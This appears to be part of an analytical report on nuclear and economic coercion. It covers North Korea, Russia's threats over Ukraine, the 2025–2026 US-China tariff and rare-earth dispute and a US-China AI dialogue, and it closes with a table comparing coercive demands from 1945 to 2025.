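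Pauly's book gives three reasons why even a sincere compeller may end up punishing a target that complies. The compeller may use the same punishment to enforce several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. It may not control its allies or its own legislature, which may want to keep punishing the target. Or the target's concessions may reveal something that makes the compeller ask for more.

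North Korea could worry about all of these. The United States also objected to its missiles, its chemical weapons and its treatment of its own people, and Congress had imposed some of the sanctions. To disarm verifiably, North Korea would have had to tell the United States where its weapons were, which would also have helped American bombers find them.

In his conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly recommends attaching each demand to its own punishment, controlling anyone who might spoil the deal and telling the target what the coercer already knows. He bases this advice on attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In his reading, these governments usually conceded after an assurance, rather than a threat, became more believable. Saddam Hussein, for example, stopped cooperating in the 1990s because he had decided nothing he did would end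 the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

Pauly's evidence is mixed. Iran cut back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, apparently because the invasion of neighboring Iraq had frightened it, although nobody had tried to reassure it. It secretly continued some of the work. Pauly also finds some support for a simpler explanation of why compellence fails, that large demands are hard to accept. Total disarmament is a very large demand, and it is very hard to accompany with a believable promise, so we cannot tell from North Korea's refusal which problem mattered more.

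South Africa is the only one of the four that built nuclear weapons, and the only country ever to have built its own and then given them up. Pauly concludes that it did so mainly because its white rulers did not want to leave the weapons to a Black-majority government. So in none of his cases did outside pressure make a state surrender finished bombs.

### Why strength can provoke resistance

The political scientist Todd Sechser has a related explanation for why strong states so often fail to coerce weak ones. A strong state can easily come back with another demand, so its target may resist the first one, even if that means fighting a war it expects to lose, to show that the strong state would suffer losses if it demanded more. In a 2016 study, he found that targets were more likely to resist if the state making the demand was close by, had attacked them before or could send forces a long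 way, all of which make another demand more likely.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think the target's reasoning may be simpler. A target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving way and may as well keep what it has. They also point out that Sechser's data could not show directly that targets feared future demands, and that some of the same factors, such as proximity, also make a threat more believable.

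They therefore ran an experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults. Participants imagined advising the US government in 2025. In the scenario, China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. If Washington refused, China would harass American forces in the area.

The experiment randomly varied two things. Some participants read that China was militarily stronger than the United States in the region, and others read that it was weaker. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the average effect of each change. The first two columns use a five-point scale, and the third uses a four-point scale.

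| Change in the story | Belief that China would carry out its threat | Belief that China would hold back if the United States conceded | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | −0.01 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese strength made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as the assurance dilemma predicts. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without noticeably weakening the threat, and made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. The effects were modest, and most of the variation in participants' answers had other causes.

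But on balance, being stronger helped China, which does not fit the claim that powerful states fail because they are powerful. Cebul and colleagues reply that the typical participant thought China had an even chance of carrying out its threat, so extra strength could still make the threat much more convincing. If a target already believes the threat, extra strength may only make it trust the promise less. This plausibly describes North Korea's position in 2017, but the experiment did not test it.

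The demand in the experiment was also much easier to meet than a demand to disarm, because the United States could defend itself just as well without recognising Japan's claim to a few islands. Participants might have cared more about China's record if the concession had left their own country defenceless.

### "Irreversible"

North Korea no longer claims to be willing to disarm. In September 2022 it passed a law on the use of its nuclear weapons. Kim said the law was meant to draw a line so that "there can be no bargaining" over them. He also said he would not surrender them even after 100 years of sanctions, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

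In March 2026 Kim told his parliament that the country's nuclear status was irreversible and ruled out trading disarmament for economic benefits (Emirates247, *Kim Jong Un : North Korea's Nuclear Status is Irreversible*, 2026). The parliament revised the constitution in the same session, and by November the government had published the text (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, 2026). The revised constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them. It also drops the goal of reunification with South Korea (Cole, *North Korea drops new constitution*, 2026).

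In June a government spokesperson called denuclearisation an "irreversibly finalised matter", according to ARY News' *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, had recently visited Pyongyang, and neither side's official account mentioned denuclearisation. In November Trump offered to meet Kim during a trip to Asia. Kim ignored the offer and days later called for more nuclear weapons while visiting the plants that make material for them, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

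Some of this may be a bargaining position, since a government that hopes to trade limits on its arsenal for concessions has reason to insist that it will never give the arsenal up. But Kim would now have to publicly contradict his own laws and speeches to disarm. That raises his audience costs, though a dictator who controls the newspapers can probably back down more easily than an elected leader.

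### When three states might use nuclear weapons

The 2022 law also lists five conditions under which North Korea might use its nuclear weapons (set out in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*). Russia published its own list in November 2024. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances.

| Possible trigger | North Korea (2022) | Russia (2024) | China |
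|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | A nuclear or other mass-destruction attack, under way or imminent | Such an attack on Russia, its allies or its forces abroad, or reliable warning of a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | Only after a nuclear attack |
| Attack on the leadership | Any strike on it, under way or imminent | Not named separately | Not a condition |
| Attack on nuclear forces | A strike on the nuclear command or a lethal attack on "important strategic targets", under way or imminent | An attack on state or military sites that would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Not a condition |
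| Threat to the state | A catastrophic crisis for the state's existence or the people's safety | A conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus | Not a condition |
| Other fighting | When it is unavoidable in order to stop a war spreading or to seize the initiative | Reliable warning of a massed attack by aircraft, missiles or drones crossing the border | Not a condition |

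Only North Korea's law names an attack on the country's leaders as grounds for using nuclear weapons. The law also requires an automatic strike if the command system is in danger. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that this strike would follow a plan "decided in advance". It need not involve a machine like the Soviet Dead Hand, since officers may simply have standing orders. The plan is presumably meant to convince the United States and South Korea that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike, but it also adds to the pressure on North Korea to use its weapons before losing them.

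These texts are a poor guide to when a state would use a nuclear weapon. Governments write them partly to frighten other governments, and keep the wording vague. North Korea alone would decide whether an attack was "imminent", and its condition about seizing the initiative could cover almost any war. It can also rewrite the list, as it did in 2022, when it replaced a 2013 law that covered only deterring and answering an attack. Since Russia published its doctrine, Ukraine has several times sent hundreds of drones into Russia in one night, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. China, conversely, could break its promise and fire first in a war it was losing, because nothing would physically prevent it.

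The texts are better evidence of what a government fears. *Why "Cheap" Threats Are Meaningful*, a study of North Korean propaganda from 1996 to 2018, found that the country made threats when its enemies held joint exercises or took steps that endangered its arsenal, such as developing missile defences. As its threats became more frequent, so did military provocations such as missile and nuclear tests. A rise in North Korean threats has so far been a warning of tests and limited clashes, but nobody has data on what would come before a nuclear attack.

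## Russia, Ukraine and the United States, 2022–2026

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and was still fighting there in December 2026. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but several of the countries that arm it do. Russia tried to deter NATO from entering the war and to compel it to stop helping Ukraine. The United States and its allies tried to deter Russia from attacking NATO or using a nuclear weapon, and to compel it to stop fighting. Both sides mostly succeeded at deterrence and failed at compellence.

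### Hints and one serious threat

On the day of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he put his nuclear forces on what he called a special regime of combat duty. Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by the end of 2024.

Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks only one of Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine was urgent. He asks whether the leader who can order a launch made the threat, whether the threat came with a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own conditions for nuclear use, and whether the state needed to act at once. He also looks for physical preparations. Western officials nearly always said they saw none, and Perkovich treats Russia's nuclear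 alert of February 2022 as a gesture.

The exception came in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian troops were driving the Russians back. On September 21 Putin said Russia would defend its territory with "all weapon systems available to us" and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land that Ukraine still held. American intelligence agencies told President Joe Biden there was up to a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt. The agencies relied partly on intercepted military communications that outsiders cannot check.

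Putin's threat was compellent insofar as it was meant to halt an advance already under way, but Ukraine kept advancing. In late October Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In November Russian troops left the city of Kherson, which he had claimed to annex six weeks earlier. The Russians retreated in good order and kept Crimea, so nobody found out what he would have done if they had been about to lose Crimea.

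Downes and Glaser expect nuclear compellent threats mainly from states that care a great deal about the outcome, cannot achieve it by conventional means and have a nuclear advantage over the target. Russia fitted this description fairly well in 2022, and Downes and Glaser judge the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine to be significant. They also expect such threats when a state cares more about the outcome than its target does, but Ukraine was fighting for its existence.

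### What the threats prevented

No NATO country has openly joined the fighting, and in March 2022 NATO refused Ukraine's request to close its skies to Russian aircraft. Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. He had already ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, before Putin's first threat of the war. So Russia's arsenal itself was probably the main deterrent, and Putin's speeches may have added little.

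The threats had a clearer effect on which weapons Ukraine received. In September 2022 Russia's foreign ministry said the United States would cross a red line by supplying longer-range missiles. The United States first delivered ATACMS, a ballistic missile, in October 2023. It sent a longer-range version in spring 2024, but did not let Ukraine fire it deep into Russia until November 2024.

*For as Long as It Works* (Idarand, 2025) concludes that Russia's nuclear threats partly worked because Western governments set red lines for themselves. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* makes the same point. Idarand also writes for an Estonian institute, and Estonia wants its allies to do more for Ukraine, so both have reason to blame Western timidity. But *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, an academic article, also finds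 that the intimidation partly succeeded in limiting military aid. American officials also gave other reasons for delays in that aid, such as small stocks of missiles. Fear of escalation probably delayed military aid by many months, although nobody can say how many.

*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) agrees that Russia's nuclear threats limited aid to Ukraine under Biden, but argues that by late October 2025 they had failed to intimidate President Trump. But that month Trump refused to send Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles. He said Ukrainians would need at least six months to learn to use them, so he may not have refused out of fear.

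### Lines crossed

Russia's threats worked best at deterring the West from new actions, and did not make it stop what it was already doing. In October 2026 the European Union was paying out a 90-billion-euro loan to Ukraine, according to Darik News' *Тръмп отмени нови санкции срещу Русия на фона на влошаващи се отношения*. American aid did shrink after Trump returned to office in January 2025. His doubts about the war probably explain this better than Russian threats do, though he accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of gambling with World War III.

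Ukraine and its supporters also did many things that Russia had warned against. Western countries sent tanks in 2023 and in spring 2024 let Ukraine fire their weapons at targets just inside Russia. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for about seven months. When Ukraine fired ATACMS missiles into Russia that November, Russia published its revised nuclear doctrine and launched a new missile with no nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

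Ukraine and the West took these steps one at a time, so no single step gave Russia much reason to start a nuclear war. Russia's restraint after one step is therefore only weak evidence that the next would be safe.

The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Fear and laughing on Russia's nuclear blackmail attempts in Ukraine* argues that Russia's nuclear weapons have long served compellence more than deterrence, and that Russia never had fixed red lines. Some Russian officials clearly have compellence in mind. In September 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said Putin might use nuclear weapons to end the war on Russia's terms, according to Știrile ProTV's *Medvedev avertizează Occidentul asupra unui Al Treilea Război Mondial*. But even if Russia wants to use its arsenal for compellence, the arsenal may still be more effective as a deterrent.

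Medvedev's threats fail Perkovich's first test because he does not control the weapons. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on November 23 Medvedev claimed Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. The week before, Putin had joined Trump and Xi Jinping in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war.

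### The attack on the bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. It had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks, which drivers parked near the bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 strategic bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia replied a few days later with a large conventional attack on Ukrainian cities.

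The raid is good evidence that a state can lose some of its nuclear-capable forces to a conventional attack without responding with nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but this attack was far from doing that, because most of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. The bombers had also been launching conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them other than disarming Russia.

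Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up the raid. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a first strike was beginning. Losing ten aircraft or missile launchers might frighten a country with a small arsenal even more.

Ukraine had arguably taken a greater risk in May 2024, when its drones damaged a radar at Armavir that detects incoming nuclear missiles. The radar was of little use against Ukrainian drones, and American officials told Kyiv they were worried. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons then either, but it still had other ways to detect an attack.

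### Deadlines for a ceasefire

In early March 2025 Trump suspended American military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing. On March 11 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Trump restored both. The pressure worked much as Truman's had on the French army in 1945, because Ukraine could not easily replace what Trump had withheld. Russia, which did not depend on the United States in this way, did not accept the ceasefire. Western leaders then tried setting deadlines for Russia.

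| Demand on Russia | Deadline | Threatened penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, French, German and Polish leaders: a 30-day ceasefire | May 12, 2025 | "Massive" sanctions, including on energy and banks | Putin offered talks with Ukraine in Istanbul instead. The EU adopted sanctions on May 20 that it had already been preparing |
| Trump: a deal to end the fighting | September 2, 2025, which he later moved up to August 8 | Tariffs of about 100 percent on countries that traded with Russia | Trump announced an extra 25 percent tariff on India but none on China, and met Putin in Alaska on August 15 |
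| Trump: progress towards peace | About September 5, 2025 | Sanctions, tariffs, both or neither | Trump imposed nothing until late October |

Russia kept fighting past each of these deadlines, and Putin avoided most of the threatened penalty. After the Alaska summit, Trump also dropped his demand for a ceasefire and adopted Putin's position that the two sides should negotiate a full peace agreement first. Each lapsed deadline gave Putin more reason to doubt the next one, as Khrushchev's lapsed deadlines over Berlin should have given the West more reason to doubt his.

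Trump was not much stricter with Ukraine. In November 2025 he gave it until the 27th to accept a 28-point peace plan or risk losing American intelligence and arms sales, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ πιέζει Ουκρανία και Ρωσία για ειρηνευτική συμφωνία*. He said of his deadlines that "if things are going well, I tend to extend them" (*Trump set November 27 deadline for Ukraine to accept U.S. "peace plan*), and this one lapsed too. Russia's nuclear weapons therefore can't be the whole reason he let Russia's deadlines pass.

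### From oil sanctions to a diesel deal

Trump imposed his heaviest penalty without setting a deadline. On October 22, 2025, after cancelling a planned summit with Putin in Budapest, he sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Together they exported more than three million barrels a day, according to Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Trump y Ucrania* (2025). Large Chinese state companies soon suspended or reduced their purchases of Russian oil. Trump said he could lift the sanctions quickly if Russia stopped the war. Putin said they would have no great effect, and Russia continued the war.

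In September 2026 Trump signed a law named after the late Senator Lindsey Graham. It gave him 30 days to impose 100 percent tariffs on all goods from the five biggest buyers of Russian crude oil. On October 16, two days before the deadline, he used a clause in the law to waive the tariffs. Diaz reports in *Trump waives Russia energy tariffs and sanctions under Graham law* that the tariffs would have risked a clash with China, India and Turkey. They also conflicted with his efforts to lower record diesel prices before the November elections. His war with Iran had helped push those prices up, and he had just arranged for Putin to release Russian diesel onto the world market.

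The White House gave a different reason, that enforcing the law would interfere with peace talks (Formosa Deportiva's *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia*). Both reasons may be true, but a government is in a weak position to punish a country for selling oil when it needs that country's diesel.

Trump did obtain some concessions. In September 2026 Russia and Ukraine agreed to pause strikes on each other's capitals while his envoys held talks (CBS News' *Trump's envoys Witkoff and Kushner visit Moscow in latest push*). In October he announced that both countries had agreed to stop attacking energy targets, but within days Zelensky ordered new strikes on Russian refineries. Like China's agreement to hold talks in 1969, these concessions required little sacrifice and were easy to reverse.

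In November, American mediators brought Russia and Ukraine together for the first time since February. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and his administration wanted a deal by January. "Americans are in a hurry, Putin is not in a hurry," one European official said, according to Gândul's Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Putin was still demanding that Ukraine give up more land in the eastern Donbas region, stay out of NATO and limit its army.

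On December 1, more than twenty months after Ukraine accepted the first American ceasefire proposal, Trump envoy Jared Kushner said the United States had asked Putin for a ceasefire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that the talks had "not been fruitful to this point" (WSOC-TV's *Kushner strikes an upbeat tone on Russia-Ukraine talks after rare Senate briefing*).

### Why pressure on Russia achieved so little

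Putin has far more at stake in the war than any American president. He has spent years and a great many Russian lives on it, and a settlement that looked like defeat might endanger his rule. The United States would prefer the war to end, but its territory and government do not depend on the outcome.

The penalties may also have been too mild, or Putin may not have believed in them. Suppose Putin would lose 30 by stopping short of his aims and 60 if Trump imposed the full tariffs. He should stop if he thinks the chance of tariffs is more than 50 percent. If several missed deadlines have persuaded him that the chance is only 20 percent, his expected loss from fighting on is only 12, so he should continue. If the penalty were a loss of only 20, he should continue even if he were certain Trump would impose it.

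Trump's sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil seem to have been too mild, since Russia kept fighting. Tariffs on Russia's customers might have hurt Russia much more, but Trump never imposed them in full because they would also have hurt Americans. By 2025 the United States bought so little from Russia that it had to put pressure on Russia through China and India, which could retaliate. The United States therefore had less leverage over Russia than one would expect from an economy about 15 times as large.

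In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy attributes the limits on American leverage over Russia to nuclear risk. That risk is a good explanation for why NATO did not use its own forces to drive the Russians out, and a partial explanation for why it was slow to send Ukraine better weapons. It is a poor explanation for the waived tariffs, because taxing Indian goods barely raises the risk of nuclear war.

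The difference between deterrence and compellence does not explain everything either. Western governments threatened severe sanctions to deter the invasion, and Russia invaded anyway. Economic threats failed both to deter Russia and to compel it, while the fear of nuclear war kept NATO out of Ukraine and probably helped keep Russia from attacking the supply routes through Poland. Nuclear risk limited how much military pressure the United States would apply, but the United States usually stopped increasing tariffs and sanctions well before that risk became a serious concern.

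## The United States and China, 2022–2026: chips, tariffs and rare earths

The United States had far more direct economic leverage over China than over Russia, because Americans bought more than $400 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. In 2025 President Trump used tariffs to demand concessions from Beijing. China responded by restricting materials that American factories needed, and by November both governments had withdrawn or suspended most of their new measures.

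The US-China trade dispute is the closest real case of a leading AI power making demands of a nuclear-armed rival, and neither side backed its demands with military threats.

### Withholding chips

The American effort to slow China's AI development began before the tariffs and relies on export controls. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began requiring a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and it intended to refuse most applications. The rule covered chips above set thresholds for computing speed and for the speed of data exchange with other chips. It also covered many chips that foreign companies made with American technology. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, produced versions for China that fell just below the thresholds, so a year later the administration tightened the rule to cover those too.

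These controls are a form of denial, not compellence, because the United States set no demand or deadline that China could meet to get the chips. Like the bombing of Osirak, the controls could succeed whatever the other government decided. Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

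Governments can still bargain over denial if the one withholding something offers to sell it, or if its rival finds a way to make withholding painful. In December 2024, after Biden widened the controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Biden did not relax the controls.

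### The exchange of 2025

Trump did use his tariffs to demand that China stop exporting the chemicals that drug gangs turn into fentanyl and open its markets to American goods. The table shows the main moves. The percentages are the general tariffs that each side added in 2025, on top of older ones.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Adds 20 percent over fentanyl | Adds 10 to 15 percent on selected goods |
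| April | Raises its added tariffs to 145 percent | Raises its own to 125 percent and requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| May 12, Geneva | Cuts to 30 percent | Cuts to 10 percent and promises to lift other retaliation |
| Late May–July | Stops sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts, then resumes them | Issues few rare-earth licences, then more |
| September–October | Extends its export blacklist to companies that listed firms at least half own; threatens another 100 percent tariff | Extends licensing to five more rare earths and to some foreign products that contain Chinese ones |
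| October 30, Busan | Cuts to 20 percent and suspends the blacklist extension for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year and agrees to buy soybeans |

The April tariffs were high enough to stop most trade between the two countries. China's main concession at the Geneva talks was to remove its retaliation against the tariffs, though the White House announced a victory in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). The two governments left access to China's markets for later talks.

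Rare earths are metals used to make strong magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. In May a shortage of these magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. In July Trump let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker AI chip that he had blocked in April. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal on magnets. If so, China had used its export controls to loosen an American one. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so the magnets may not have been the only reason.

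Most of what the two sides gave up at Busan was new. The blacklist extension was a month old and China's October controls were three weeks old. Washington also agreed to delay action against China's shipbuilding industry, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Loss aversion may help explain the deal, since a government should find it easier to give up a restriction it has barely begun to rely on. But such deals also give governments a reason to invent restrictions to trade away.

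China kept the licensing system it had set up in April, so it could slow shipments again at any time. The United States kept its extra 20 percent tariff until February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorize tariffs.

### Why China's counter-threat worked

China mined 60 percent of the world's rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium. Other countries have rare earth deposits, but mines and refineries take years to build, while Ford ran out of magnets within weeks.

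The licensing system also suited compellence unusually well. Chinese officials could approve shipments to a carmaker and refuse a missile manufacturer, or delay all shipments for a month. They could stop the harm at once by approving pending applications, which made their promise of relief easy to believe. Once the system existed, they could hurt American companies by not answering their applications, much as Soviet troops outside Berlin only had to stay at their barriers. China also gave up little income, because rare earths are a tiny part of its exports.

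Tariffs were a clumsier instrument because they hurt Chinese exporters but also had to be paid immediately by American importers, on goods from toys to machine parts. Trump would therefore have had reasons to retreat in May 2025 even if China had kept exporting rare-earth magnets. Investors had been selling American government bonds, and retailers were warning of empty shelves. The rare-earth controls seem to have mattered more in the summer and autumn. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, concludes that they "helped pressure Washington to back down".

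China's advantage may not last. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price. But Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said during the September 2026 truce talks that the Americans could not end their dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would come back asking for magnets, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*.

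### A threat easier to believe than nuclear war

Neither the United States nor China seems to have tied its nuclear arsenal to the dispute over chips, tariffs and rare earths. The White House does say that Trump called for arms-control talks with China and Russia when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen that November, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

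A threat to withhold rare earths can put more pressure on a government than the danger of nuclear war, because it is much more believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would lose 20 units if China cut off its rare earths and 1,000 in a nuclear war. If Washington thinks that keeping its tariffs carries a 90 percent chance of a cut-off and a one-in-10,000 chance of nuclear war, its expected losses are 18 from the cut-off and 0.1 from the war. It would then have good reason to compromise over tariffs, almost entirely because of the rare earths.

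Other countries' experience also suggests that China's nuclear arsenal was not what protected it. India has nuclear weapons, but in August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many of its goods to 50 percent. Britain, also nuclear-armed, accepted a general tariff of 10 percent. The European Union, with a much larger economy than either, accepted 15 percent without carrying out the retaliation it had prepared. The comparison is imperfect because European governments depended on American military protection and China did not. Still, China's control of supplies that the United States could not replace set it apart more than its warheads did.

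China's nuclear weapons may have helped keep the dispute peaceful by making any use of force extremely dangerous. But the United States would have been very unlikely to go to war over magnets even if China had no nuclear weapons.

### The truce in 2026

The two governments spent much of 2026 negotiating over trade. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House announced that China would buy 200 Boeing jets and $17 billion of farm goods (Fox 10 Phoenix's *China to buy $17 billion in agricultural goods, 200 Boeing jets* (2026)). In September the two governments agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and moved the end of the truce from November 10, 2026 to January 10, 2027.

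In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to "fully and immediately" carry out the promises it made in Busan. A former senior official told The National that some in the US government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered". China can easily fall behind on its promises without openly breaking them, because a late licence or a small soybean order can have an innocent explanation.

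Trump became more willing to sell chips to China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 he suggested that sales of Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). His conditions concerned American revenue and the American lead in chips, and he did not ask China to change its behaviour in return.

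On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule to close a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with it.

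China's next move was conciliatory. On November 24 it extended the suspension of its 2024 minerals ban until January 27, 2027, though it still forbade sales to the American military. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over its excess manufacturing capacity.

China's leverage therefore did not stop the United States from tightening the chip controls again. Using that leverage would have ended the truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls and bargain with the friendlier members of Trump's administration, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China may also have been saving its threat for the talks due before January 10.

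Most of what the United States obtained by threat was the removal of Chinese measures that its own actions had provoked. Fentanyl is a partial exception. China promised new controls on the chemicals used to make it while the US tariff was in force, but Trump halved the tariff in return. The aircraft orders and the lower tariffs came from an exchange of concessions.

### Two accounts of one dialogue

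Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during the trade talks before Xi's September visit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

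The two governments described the agreement differently. The American list of outcomes, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no such agreement. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said separately that it "respects the US side's wording", but it did not adopt the term. Only the American list includes Chinese coal purchases and continuing work on rare-earth shortages.

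The difference over the name matters little, since both texts provide for the same talks and channel. In November Bessent said either country would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the planned US-China AI incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country was a likely example. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

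None of these arrangements requires China to limit its AI programme. Trump's public demands of 2025 and 2026 concerned drugs, trade and minerals. The chip controls were meant to hold the programme back, but they did not require China to train smaller models or admit inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could sustain.

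Trump also had a reason not to ask for more. A demand that China slow down would have invited the same demand in return, and he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He claimed that the United States led by at least a year and said he did not want to share that lead. China's refusal to make large concessions over trade is therefore only indirect evidence of how it would respond to a demand about AI.

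## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eleven demands. The target had nuclear weapons in every case except the first. "Next risky move" shows which side had to escalate or accept the status quo.

| Case | Demand | What the target would lose | Next risky move | Deadline | Assurance | Way to save face | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US to Soviet Union, 1945 | Broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria | Control of new satellites | US | None | Treaty to keep Germany disarmed | None | Token changes |
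| Soviet Union to the West, 1948 | Withdraw Berlin currency, delay West German state | Position in Berlin and Germany | West, then Soviet Union after the airlift began | None, but supplies were short | End of blockade | None | Refused |
| Soviet Union to the West, 1958 and 1961 | Leave West Berlin | The city and allies' trust | Soviet Union | Six months, then end of 1961 | Weak | "Free city" label | Refused |
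| US to Soviet Union, 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Missiles that had just arrived | US | About a day | No invasion, Jupiters removed | Cuba was now safe | Complied |
| Soviet Union to China, 1969 | Return to border talks | A condition about old treaties | Soviet Union | None | Very weak | Could attend and concede nothing | Complied after second threat |
| India to Pakistan, 1999 | Leave the Kargil posts | Posts it had just seized | India, then Pakistan | None | Weak | "Freedom fighters" would leave | Withdrew while losing |
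| India to Pakistan, 2001–02 | Hand over twenty men, stop militants | Groups it had long backed | India | None | Weak | Promise made to Washington | Partial and brief |
| India to Pakistan, 2025 | End support for militants | The same groups | India, then both | None | Attacks only "paused" | None | No clear change |
| US to North Korea, 2017–19 | Give up nuclear weapons | Protection from attack | US | None | Security guarantees, hard to believe | Summits, vague wording | Talks and a pause in tests |
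| US and Europe to Russia, 2025 | Cease fire in Ukraine | War aims | US and Europe | Several, all lapsed | Sanctions relief | Peace talks | Brief, limited pauses |
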